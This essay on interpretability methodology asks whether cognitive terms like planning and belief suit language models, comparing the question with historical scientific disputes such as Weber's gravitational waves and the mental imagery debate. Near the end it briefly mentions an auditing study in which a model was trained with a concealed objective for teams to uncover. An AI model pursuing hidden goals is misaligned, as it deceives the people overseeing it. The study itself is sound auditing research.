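A feature can seem to represent different things depending on whether we judge it by the information it carries or by how the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 the Spanish sentence "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es", which should continue with "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). The relevant features responded to the English word "octopus", which has no grammatical gender. Judged by information, they may represent the animal or its English name, neither of which determines whether the Spanish article should be "el" or "la". Judged by use, they might represent "pulpo", which does determine it. The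 planning experiments were less successful in Spanish than in English, as one would expect if the features lacked the gender, but the models may also just be worse at Spanish.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) considers it possible that a model trained only on text represents the world through internal structures that mirror it. But before concluding that a model does this, researchers would have to rule out that the structures represent something more modest, such as patterns among words.

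Attributing a belief to a model also creates expectations that researchers can test. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as someone with that belief would. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit therefore changed something narrower than what we would normally call a belief.

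Chalmers argues that even if AI systems have no minds and so cannot have ordinary attitudes, researchers can define generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. This avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds, but if a thermostat has goals, it is not very informative to say that Claude has them too. It is more informative to say which goals Claude has and how flexibly it pursues them.

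### Behaviour first

Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to cases where a language model coins a name for something new. Such cases are hard to explain if the model only passes on meanings from human texts, and easier if it has beliefs and desires of its own.

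Friedman and Duede argue that the usual internal tests are too coarse to tell similar attitudes apart, though they don't insist on a definition. Their best example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent, and act accordingly, without believing it. Either state could influence what a model writes, appear in many domains and fit with its other states, so a probe could pass these tests whichever state it detected. The two states respond differently when circumstances change, because belief responds to evidence while acceptance also depends on practical stakes. Researchers should therefore keep the evidence fixed and vary the stakes, and more generally observe the model with different prompts, conversation histories and tools.

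The paper supports this with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field, and scientists had studied them by applying signals to the whole fish. The scientists didn't realise that prey produce signals covering a smaller area until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

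One reply is that behaviour underdetermines attitudes too, just as researchers could not tell from the small XOR network's outputs which algorithm produced them. Researchers could also record internal states while varying the stakes, so the example of acceptance is a reason to test models in more situations, not a reason to avoid studying their internals. Williams and colleagues similarly reject the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic methods, because scientists need behaviour to identify what a mechanism has to explain.

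*A behavioural and representational evaluation of goal* combines evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from its internal activity. It tests GPT-OSS-20B on navigating a grid towards a goal, and decodes from the model's activity a rough map of where the agent and the goal were. Errors in this map could explain a substantial share of the apparent failures. Friedman and Duede are right that a circuit studied on one kind of prompt can't determine which attitude a model has. But here, an observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the agent was not pursuing the goal, when it was heading for the wrong place.

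### Do cognitive words add anything?

Deflationary critics think cognitive words add nothing to a description of the mechanism. Their best argument is that a full description would, in principle, be enough to predict everything the model will do, so calling the mechanism planning can't improve the predictions. The word may even make them worse by suggesting that the model resembles a person in other ways.

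A more common argument is that language models only predict the next token and therefore cannot plan or reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does, and language models are also trained later for other purposes. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* connects meaning with intentions that language models supposedly lack. Using that supposed lack against evidence of planning assumes the answer, because the evidence is partly about whether models have anything like intentions.

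Chalmers answers the stronger argument by saying that a purely algorithmic explanation may be too complicated for people to follow, does not give the system's reasons, and can miss generalisations. The last point is the most testable. Ward (2026) gives a criterion for directive representations, which are internal states that shape what a system does. They help explain how a system achieves a particular outcome when conditions vary.

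This applies to an example in the post on axes of planning. Two robots travel one mile north every day, but only one is trying to reach the North Pole. As long as the way is clear, "it wants to reach the pole" and "it goes north" predict the same behavior. If a lake is in the way, the robot with the goal should go around it and then turn north again.

Researchers could create a similar obstacle for Qwen-3 by adding "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is planning to write "accountant", it might write "certified accountant", which is grammatical after "a" and still includes the planned word. "Certified" is a likely word here anyway, so they would need to check whether suppressing the "accountant" features makes it less likely. If it doesn't, the model is probably just completing a familiar phrase.

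### Verbal disputes and disputes about the next experiment

A dispute is verbal if both sides expect the same result from every experiment and would have nothing left to disagree about if they stopped using the disputed word. Chalmers thinks "belief" covers several notions, and arguments over which one is real belief are at least partly verbal. If one person says planning requires backward planning and another says it requires search, their disagreement is also verbal, as long as neither expects anything beyond the findings about "accountant". The disagreement about rhymes is partly verbal too. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, but they also observe that limited planning capacities are enough to rhyme reasonably well.

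The word "planning" matters when people use it to predict something new. It usually refers to a general ability, so someone who hears that Qwen-3 14B plans whether to write "a" or "an" may expect it to plan its rhymes too. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in rhyming couplets, and they describe the two tasks' mechanisms as distinct. They suggest that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with whatever reduces their training errors most. Successful circuits often follow a common pattern, in which features for a later word activate features that prepare for it. It is safer to predict that other planning circuits will follow this pattern than to predict that a model able to plan one thing can plan another.

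Different meanings of "reasoning" also lead to different predictions. People who say that Claude reasons its way from Dallas to Austin and people who say that it makes two associations in a row agree about every result so far. They could disagree about a prompt that tells a story in which Dallas has become part of Oklahoma, then asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If "reasoning" means being able to combine whatever facts are available, Claude should answer "Oklahoma City". If it means only chaining associations stored during training, there is less reason to expect this answer.

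### Comparing explanations by their virtues

When several explanations fit the results, researchers can compare their other merits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a list of explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One of their motives was the dispute over how small networks combine card shuffles. They consider three virtues the most important for choosing between explanations:

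- **Simplicity.** The explanation posits few entities, has a short description or can be generated by a short program.
- **Fruitfulness.** It gives a high probability to data that nobody had when they devised it.
- **Being hard to vary.** Small changes to it make it worse.

Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation ties several results together. For results x₁ to xₙ and an explanation E, it is

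log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose an intervention changes both the article and the noun. A single "accountant" feature might control both, or two unrelated features might. Assume for illustration that each change has a probability of 0.5 under either explanation, so the product of their probabilities is 0.25. With a single feature, the changes always occur together, so their joint probability is 0.5. The ratio of the joint probability to the product is then 2, and co-explanation is 1 bit. With unrelated features, the joint probability is 0.25, so the ratio is 1 and co-explanation is 0 bits. Observing both changes therefore favours the single feature by 2 to 1, although neither change alone favours it.

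Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuit explanations are accurate and falsifiable but weak on co-explanation, unification and appeal to general laws, because researchers tend to study one circuit at a time. A cognitive word could help here, since the short claim "the model plans" covers articles, verbs and rhymes. But the claim has to hold for all three, and it did badly on fruitfulness for the couplets.

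A defender could repair the claim by adding "except in rhymes". To discourage such repairs, Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by taking the logarithm of its accuracy and subtracting its complexity, and they call it hard to vary if no small change raises the score. An exception that improves the fit by 2 bits but takes 6 bits to state lowers the score by 4. The same test applies to the workspace account whenever its defenders classify a task as automatic only after seeing the result.

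These scores depend on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and that interpretability has no settled measure. Van Fraassen would also object that simplicity is a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. Fruitfulness is less open to this objection because it depends on how well an explanation predicts new results.

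The companion paper *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds a requirement called explanatory faithfulness. The steps of an explanation must match the model's internal activity layer by layer, not just give the same output. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fails this requirement even though it arrives at 95. But "the model plans to write 'accountant' and so writes 'an'" can describe the same steps as "the 'accountant' features activate features that promote 'an'". The two descriptions are then equally faithful and fit the existing results equally well. The description that uses "plans" can be better only if it leads researchers to expect something that they then find, such as a detour around an unwanted "a".

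## How disputes of this kind have closed in other sciences

Scientists in other fields have often had to choose between accounts that fit the same results, and most of their disputes eventually ended. *Scientific Controversies* (1987), edited by H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan, collects studies of how such disputes end, which its contributors call closure. Tom Beauchamp's chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), treats closure as an outcome that any process can produce, and allows that a dispute can close without reaching the truth. The end of a dispute is therefore weak evidence that the winning account is right, unless we also know why scientists stopped arguing.

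### Ways for a dispute to end

In a chapter of the same book, Ernan McMullin distinguishes three ways a controversy can end (summarised in Vallverdú 2005, *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*). In resolution, evidence and argument settle the matter. For example, most cosmologists gave up the steady-state theory, in which the universe has always looked much the same, after radio astronomers reported in 1965 that they had found the faint radiation expected from a hot Big Bang. Closure, in McMullin's narrower sense, comes from something other than evidence, such as a law. In 1948, for example, the Soviet government ended open debate about genetics by backing the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressing his opponents.

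A dispute ends by abandonment when the participants lose interest or die. Vallverdú's example is the quarrel between Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who thought that the nervous system consists of separate cells, and Camillo Golgi, who thought that it is one continuous network. Both men had died by the 1950s, when electron microscopes showed gaps between the cells. A dispute that ends by abandonment for the people who started it can thus still be resolved later.

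Beauchamp lists five kinds of closure. The examples below are not his.

| Kind of closure | What ends the dispute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Evidence that settles the point | Physicists gave up a claim that neutrinos travel faster than light after finding a badly connected cable |
| Consensus | Agreement that the results are good enough, without a decisive argument | Doctors accepted that smoking causes lung cancer on the strength of many imperfect studies |
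| Procedure | A set of steps fixed beforehand | In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto |
| Natural death | A loss of interest in the question | Biologists stopped arguing over whether living things contain a vital force |
| Negotiation | A deal between the parties | In 1987 the French and US governments agreed to share credit for discovering the virus that causes AIDS |

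Vallverdú adds a kind of closure described by the sociologist Wiebe Bijker, in which the problem is redefined. Early makers of air-filled bicycle tyres sold them as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem. When the tyres won races, the cyclists accepted them as a solution to a different problem, how to ride faster.

The vote on Pluto is the closest of these examples to a dispute about whether a model "plans". Astronomers on both sides agreed about Pluto's size and orbit, so they could settle the matter only by deciding how to use the word "planet". Disagreements about method, which McMullin classes separately as disputes over principles, can be harder to end than disagreements about facts. One continues in cosmology, where researchers generally accept that a scientific theory must be testable but do not agree on what testability means (Kragh, 2012, *Criteria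 of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History*).

### Weber's gravitational waves

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars, which should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Heat makes a bar vibrate too, so Weber compared bars about 1,000 kilometres apart and counted the moments when both recorded a strong vibration. To find out how many coincidences to expect by chance, he shifted one record in time and counted again. Real waves should produce extra coincidences only when there is no shift.

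Six other groups looked for the gravitational waves that Weber reported and found none. His rate of detection was also about 1,000 times what calculations from Einstein's theory implied, according to Nautilus' history of the episode, *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. But the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied the dispute as it unfolded, argued in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that the failed replications could not settle it by themselves. To tell whether a detector works, physicists need to know whether it gives the right result. Nobody knew whether a working detector should find waves, and the only way to find out was to use one. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

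Collins also studied a physicist who had great trouble building a copy of a powerful laser. In that case, "the circle was readily broken", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes him, because everyone agreed that a working laser could vaporise concrete. The gravitational-wave detectors had no such agreed test.

In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had good reasons to reject his claim without first knowing whether the waves existed. Collins had described a circle in which a correct outcome is one from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Franklin's way out is to check the apparatus on something else, as the critics did when they sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber's preferred method of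 analysis failed to detect such pulses, both when he used it and when the critics did.

Weber admitted that the critics' linear algorithm was better at detecting short pulses, but he thought that real gravitational waves produced longer ones, which his non-linear algorithm would detect more easily. If so, the test with short pulses was unfair to him. However, the critics had also run his algorithm on their own data and still found no waves.

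He had also suggested that a bar might store energy and release it when a wave passed, which would make it more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Ronald Drever and colleagues tested this by sending in pulses for two months that were too weak to detect unless stored energy amplified them, and none were amplified. They then sent in five equal pulses in a row. If the first pulses had used up stored energy, the later ones should have looked weaker, but all five looked about the same.

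Weber also admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his detectors, and he reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings turned out to be four hours apart. His critics, by contrast, had exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. By 1975 nearly all physicists in the field had rejected Weber's claim.

### Did the evidence close the dispute?

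Collins has not conceded the point about calibration. He argues that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the test pulses, which were electrical and might not affect a bar as a gravitational wave does. Some groups did calibrate with gravity, by moving heavy masses near a detector. Weber could have rejected those tests too, since the pull of a nearby mass is not a wave from a distant star. Collins adds that Franklin misreads him, because he never said that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

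Franklin and Slobodan Perović, who wrote the encyclopedia's notes, accept that Collins's questions about calibration deserve an answer, but they consider the case atypical. In most experiments, they argue, the test signal is clearly a suitable stand-in for the real one, and when this is unclear, physicists put considerable effort into showing that it is suitable. Boyd (2021), in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, accepts that calibration always relies on earlier assumptions but does not think this makes it circular, because physicists adopt the assumptions provisionally and can revise them when later results conflict with them.

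Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate what is possible from what is probable. Collins is right that Weber could always reject the evidence without contradicting himself. But Weber needed a separate excuse for the test pulses, for his algorithm's failure on other people's data, and for the results of Drever and colleagues. Each excuse made his account less probable, and some led to predictions that failed. The six failed searches alone would have been weaker evidence, since all six detectors could have shared a fault.

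Collins is also right that the dispute didn't close only through argument. In 1976 Weber and his colleagues published a detailed defence, with evidence that the excess of coincidences did not depend on where they set the threshold for counting a pulse. Other physicists cited this paper and a follow-up letter seven times between 1977 and 1981, but nobody in the field published an answer. They had stopped taking his results seriously. Ignoring the defence may have been partly a sensible use of time, but it means that in its final stage the dispute faded more than it was resolved.

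Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, with instruments far more sensitive than Weber's bars. Those waves were much too weak for his bars to have detected, so the discovery showed that detection was possible but did not support his claim to have achieved it.

### The mental imagery debate

Philosophers and psychologists have debated whether people picturing a map use something like an internal picture or something more like a set of sentences. Pictorialists think mental images represent things in roughly the way pictures do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn were among the most prominent defenders of the alternative, descriptionalism. This debate resembles the disputes about language models more closely than Weber's case does, because the two sides accepted many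 of the same results but disagreed about the representation behind them.

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and two colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1978. Participants memorised a map of an invented island with seven landmarks, such as a hut, a well and a tree. Once the map was gone, they pictured it and focused on one landmark. They then heard the name of another, imagined a speck moving to it in a straight line, and pressed a button when it arrived. Across the 21 pairs of landmarks, response time rose almost in proportion to the distance between them, as one would expect if people were scanning an internal picture.

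Pylyshyn thought that participants told to imagine a moving speck were simulating a journey, and that they took longer over greater distances because they knew that travelling further takes longer. *Imagery, Mental*, an encyclopedia article, sets out his argument in two parts. First, a built-in scanning mechanism should run at a standard rate whatever a person believes, but imagery changes with beliefs and background knowledge, which Pylyshyn called cognitive penetrability. Second, tacit knowledge, which people use without stating it, is enough to explain the reaction times. In the abstract of his paper, Pylyshyn reports that changing the instructions or the exact form of the task can critically alter the results for both scanning and rotating images. When participants instead imagined a light going out at one landmark and coming on at another, distance no longer affected their reaction times.

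The original scanning result was therefore about equally likely on either account. Later experiments tried to remove the instruction that Pylyshyn blamed. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker showed people a few dots, removed them, then showed an arrow and asked whether it pointed to where a dot had been. Responses took longer when the dot had been further away, even though the researchers did not mention images or scanning. Tacit knowledge is a less natural explanation here, because nobody had asked the participants to simulate a movement, but it remains possible, since they might have chosen to do so.

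### Anderson's mimicry argument

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that experiments of this kind could not decide the question. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that work on it, and a suitable change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

Suppose the pictorial theory says that a person turns a stimulus s into an image E(s), changes the image by a process T, and produces a response by a rule R:

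response = R(T(E(s)))

Now let f be a translation that turns every possible image into its own unique description, and let f⁻¹ turn the description back into the image. The rival theory stores f(E(s)) instead of E(s). To change a description, it uses the process f(T(f⁻¹(…))), and to respond, it uses R(f⁻¹(…)). Putting these together gives

R(f⁻¹(f(T(f⁻¹(f(E(s)))))))

Each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it, which leaves R(T(E(s))). The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus.

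Pictorialists and descriptionalists both need an assumption about the mental process to explain response times. Suppose people take 20 milliseconds per degree to rotate an imagined letter, so a quarter turn takes 1.8 seconds. A pictorialist says that people turn an internal picture through every angle on the way. A descriptionalist can say that they store "letter R, angle 0" and add 1 to the angle every 20 milliseconds, which also takes 1.8 seconds. Neither an image nor a description has to go through the intermediate angles, as the experiment with the lights suggests for images.

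Pylyshyn and others replied in 1979 that the formula guarantees the same responses but not the same speed. A mind that had to translate each description into an image and back might need too much time or memory. Anderson's rival theory also takes its predictions from the theory it copies, so it gives no reason to expect a new result. These are good reasons to prefer one theory to another, but they do not show that a well-designed rival must fail.

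The translation f plays the same role as the alignment map in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Such a map can match a network to nearly any algorithm that gives the right answers. Anderson's argument assumes that researchers see only stimuli and responses. Sutter and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect, because their maps still hold when researchers swap internal states. Both problems become manageable once researchers restrict the translations they accept, but people who dislike the result can question the restriction.

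### Did brain imaging end the debate?

Anderson allowed that physiological evidence might decide between pictures and descriptions, and Kosslyn and others began to collect it in the 1990s. The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, is laid out like a distorted map of the retina, so neighbouring points on the retina correspond to neighbouring points in the cortex. In 1995 Kosslyn and colleagues reported that this area was active when people imagined objects with their eyes closed, and that the location of the activity depended on the size of the imagined object, much as it does for objects that people see. In 1999 Kosslyn and colleagues temporarily disrupted the area with magnetic pulses, which slowed people down when they compared patterns of stripes, whether they were looking at the patterns or remembering them.

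In terms of Pearl's ladder, the scans provide association and the magnetic pulses provide intervention. Together they make it hard to deny that imagery involves the map-like parts of the brain. But Pylyshyn denied that this evidence showed pictures in the head. Activity can be laid out like a picture without the brain using it as one, just as a probe can read information that a network does not use. He also pointed out that the map in the cortex is flat and covers only what the eyes take in, whereas people can imagine a scene all around them, and that some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex can still form images.

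Joel Pearson and Kosslyn titled a 2015 paper in part "ending the imagery debate", but not everyone agrees that imaging ended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* lists critics of picture theory who were still publishing after the main imaging results, including Pylyshyn in 2005 and Nigel Thomas in 2009. The evidence did narrow the range of reasonable views. A descriptionalist now has to explain why map-like brain areas are active during imagery and why disrupting them affects it. However, the dispute over what makes something a picture is partly about what the word means.

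Many researchers have moved on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the argument between Kosslyn and Pylyshyn as having dominated the second phase of experiments on imagery, and says the literature still neglects what imagery is for. The debate therefore ended in different ways for different people. Brain imaging partly resolved it, and much of the rest ended because researchers turned to a different question.

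### Deciding when to stop

Experimenters also have to decide when a single result is good enough to publish. Peter Galison studied this decision in *How Experiments End* (1987). According to Boyd, Galison wanted to know how physicists become confident that an effect will not go away. One of his cases shows the danger of stopping early. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of iron for which their theory predicted a value of 1. They obtained 1.02 and 1.45, and favoured the first. Later experimenters found the true value is close to 2.

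In another of his cases, physicists at Fermilab in the 1970s tried hard to get rid of a signal that seemed to come from a new kind of particle interaction, the weak neutral current. This interaction produces no muon (a heavier relative of the electron), but an ordinary interaction would look the same if its muon flew off at a wide angle and missed the detector. The physicists altered their detector and their analysis, and for a time the signal seemed to disappear. They accepted the signal as real when they could no longer find a way to remove it.

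These examples suggest asking of any circuit whether the researchers stopped when the result matched their expectations or when they had run out of ways to make it disappear. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise its rhymes, so they had at least not set out to find planning features. The risk of stopping at an expected result is greater when researchers choose the layer or strength at which steering works best. Critics accused Weber of adjusting his threshold in the same way, and he eventually gave a good response by publishing his results for a range of thresholds.

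### Equivalence can be temporary

Philosophers sometimes argue that choices between theories can never rest on evidence alone, because every successful theory has rivals that fit equally well. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked this argument in 1991. Two theories are empirically equivalent, in the definition given by Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, if they have the same observational consequences. Laudan and Leplin argued that this can change, for three reasons:

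1. New instruments change what people can observe.
2. A theory usually needs auxiliary assumptions to produce predictions.
3. The auxiliary assumptions that scientists accept change over time.

Two theories that make the same predictions about everything we can observe today may therefore differ on what we can observe later. This happened on a small scale with the XOR networks, where interchange interventions eliminated most of the algorithms that gave the right outputs. A better transcoder could similarly help decide between rival accounts of the rabbit couplet if it revealed features that only one of them predicts.

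Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support a theory without being one of its consequences. In one of their examples, magnetism in old rocks supports the theory that continents have moved, and that theory implies that regions once had different climates. The magnetism therefore supports the claim about climate, even though it is not a consequence of that claim. Similarly, if interpretability experiments on many models confirmed a general account of how transformers prepare later words, they would support applying that account to a particular model even where direct tests were inconclusive.

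The argument shows that equivalent descriptions may not stay equivalent, but it can't guarantee that later evidence will distinguish a particular pair. It doesn't help when two descriptions differ only in how they use the word "reasoning", because better instruments would give both sides the same results.

Even when the evidence favours one of the available theories, the true one may be a theory that nobody has thought of yet. Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and carry traits to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin did not seriously consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both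 developed from the same inherited material, although the evidence of the time was compatible with this idea.

Most of the controls that interpretability researchers use also work by ruling out rival explanations. A comparison with random neurons or with other inputs rules out one rival at a time and cannot rule out an explanation that nobody has proposed. In the group-multiplication dispute, for example, neither side had proposed the account that reconciled them. Unlike Darwin, however, researchers studying a very small network can define a class of explanations and have a computer check every one. The true explanation may still lie outside that class.

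### Which of these means does interpretability have?

Four things helped to close or narrow the disputes described above. Interpretability has some version of each.

| Means of closure | Elsewhere | In interpretability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on known cases | Pulses of known energy in the aluminium bars | Networks trained to follow a known algorithm | The known cases are small or artificial |
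| Independent methods | Several detectors, with shared data and programs | Probes, steering, patching and transcoders on the same open models | Methods can share assumptions, and studies differ in models and settings |
| Predictions agreed in advance | The 1919 eclipse | A few tests proposed by critics | Still uncommon |
| A changed question | What imagery is for | How much of an answer depends on an intermediate step | The original question may remain open |

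Calibration has advanced furthest. On networks with a known algorithm, Sutter and colleagues' linear maps passed and their non-linear maps failed, much as Weber's analysis failed on the test pulses. A 2025 exercise at Anthropic went further by hiding the answer from the testers. Researchers gave a language model a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

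Collins's objection applies here too. A network trained to follow a formula may store its variables more neatly than a language model trained on ordinary text, so a method could pass every calibration test and still fail on the models people care about. Gravitational-wave physicists faced a similar doubt, but they had a theory that described the signal they were looking for, whereas no theory specifies what a plan should look like inside a transformer.

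Independent methods help only if they do not share a weakness. Vallverdú's main case study, the long dispute over whether saccharin is toxic, shows how such a weakness can go unnoticed. One way of making saccharin left up to 31 impurities and another left up to 23, and researchers later suspected one of them of causing cancer. Many studies did not say how their saccharin was made, so two laboratories could test different mixtures under the same name. The rhyme replications have a similar problem, because papers that test "planning" use different positions, prompts and steering strengths. Sharing prompts and code, as Weber's critics shared their data and programs, would make it easier to tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the methods.

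Agreeing on predictions in advance prevents people from reinterpreting a result once they know it. Before the solar eclipse of 1919, British astronomers set out three possible results. Starlight passing the Sun might not bend at all, might bend by about 0.87 arcseconds, as a calculation from Newton's theory suggested, or might bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, as Einstein predicted. The measurements they relied on favoured Einstein. But they set aside a group of blurred photographs that gave a result closer to the Newtonian figure, and Boyd notes that people have questioned their reasons. An advance agreement should therefore cover which data count as well as what each side predicts.

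Even when both sides agree on predictions in advance, the results may not end a dispute. In 2025 a large collaboration published tests of global workspace theory and a rival theory of consciousness, using predictions that supporters of both had approved. The results challenged important parts of each theory, but neither side abandoned its theory. This is still progress, because supporters can no longer claim that their theory predicted all the results.

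Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, a web page with guidelines for interpretability research, recommends something close to an advance agreement. Researchers who label a claim "underdetermined" should state each rival account and its predictions, and name at least one experiment that would distinguish the accounts. The page's example is a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. The circuit may track which variable name belongs to which argument, or it may just copy from a fixed position. Patching results fit both accounts, but the accounts predict different outputs if the names are reordered.

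The page lists three ways to remove the label: an experiment may favour one account, the accounts may turn out to be the same claim in different words, or a more general account may replace them all. It doesn't mention that disputes can also end because researchers lose interest, which the history of science suggests is common.

### Where the analogy fails

Weber could always say that his critics had built different detectors. Researchers studying an open model can't use this excuse, because two laboratories can download the same weights, run the same prompt and record almost exactly the same activity at every layer. They can also return the network to its earlier state after each intervention and try another one. Kosslyn could disrupt a region of someone's brain for a few minutes, but he couldn't replace the activity for "hut" with the activity for "well" and leave everything else unchanged.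 Being able to do so might have resolved much of his disagreement with Pylyshyn.

The regress remains even when researchers can copy a model exactly. Suppose they suppress what they take to be a planning feature and the rhyme stays the same. They can repeat the experiment a thousand times without learning whether the model had no plan or they had found the wrong feature. They need a separate test of the feature, just as the physicists needed pulses from a known source. And because every copy is the same trained network, even perfect replication gives little evidence about what other models do.

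Quick experiments also make it easier for researchers to fool themselves. Building a gravitational-wave detector took years, whereas an interpretability researcher can try hundreds of combinations of layer, feature and strength in a day and report the one that works. A result chosen this way needs testing on new prompts, with the settings fixed beforehand.

When a company keeps a model closed, outsiders get none of the advantages of copying. A comparable case in physics is DAMA/LIBRA, an experiment that has reported a dark matter signal for decades. No other experiment has corroborated the signal, and Boyd writes that other physicists seem suspicious of the group's "opaque and proprietary tendencies". Anthropic has published far more about its methods than that description suggests, but outside researchers still cannot repeat the rabbit experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

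Physicists returned to gravitational waves after Weber because the question had not changed. Language models, by contrast, go out of date within months, and researchers may turn to a newer model before they have settled what an older one was doing. Someone can reopen the question later if the older model's weights are public, but otherwise the dispute may end when the company stops running the model.
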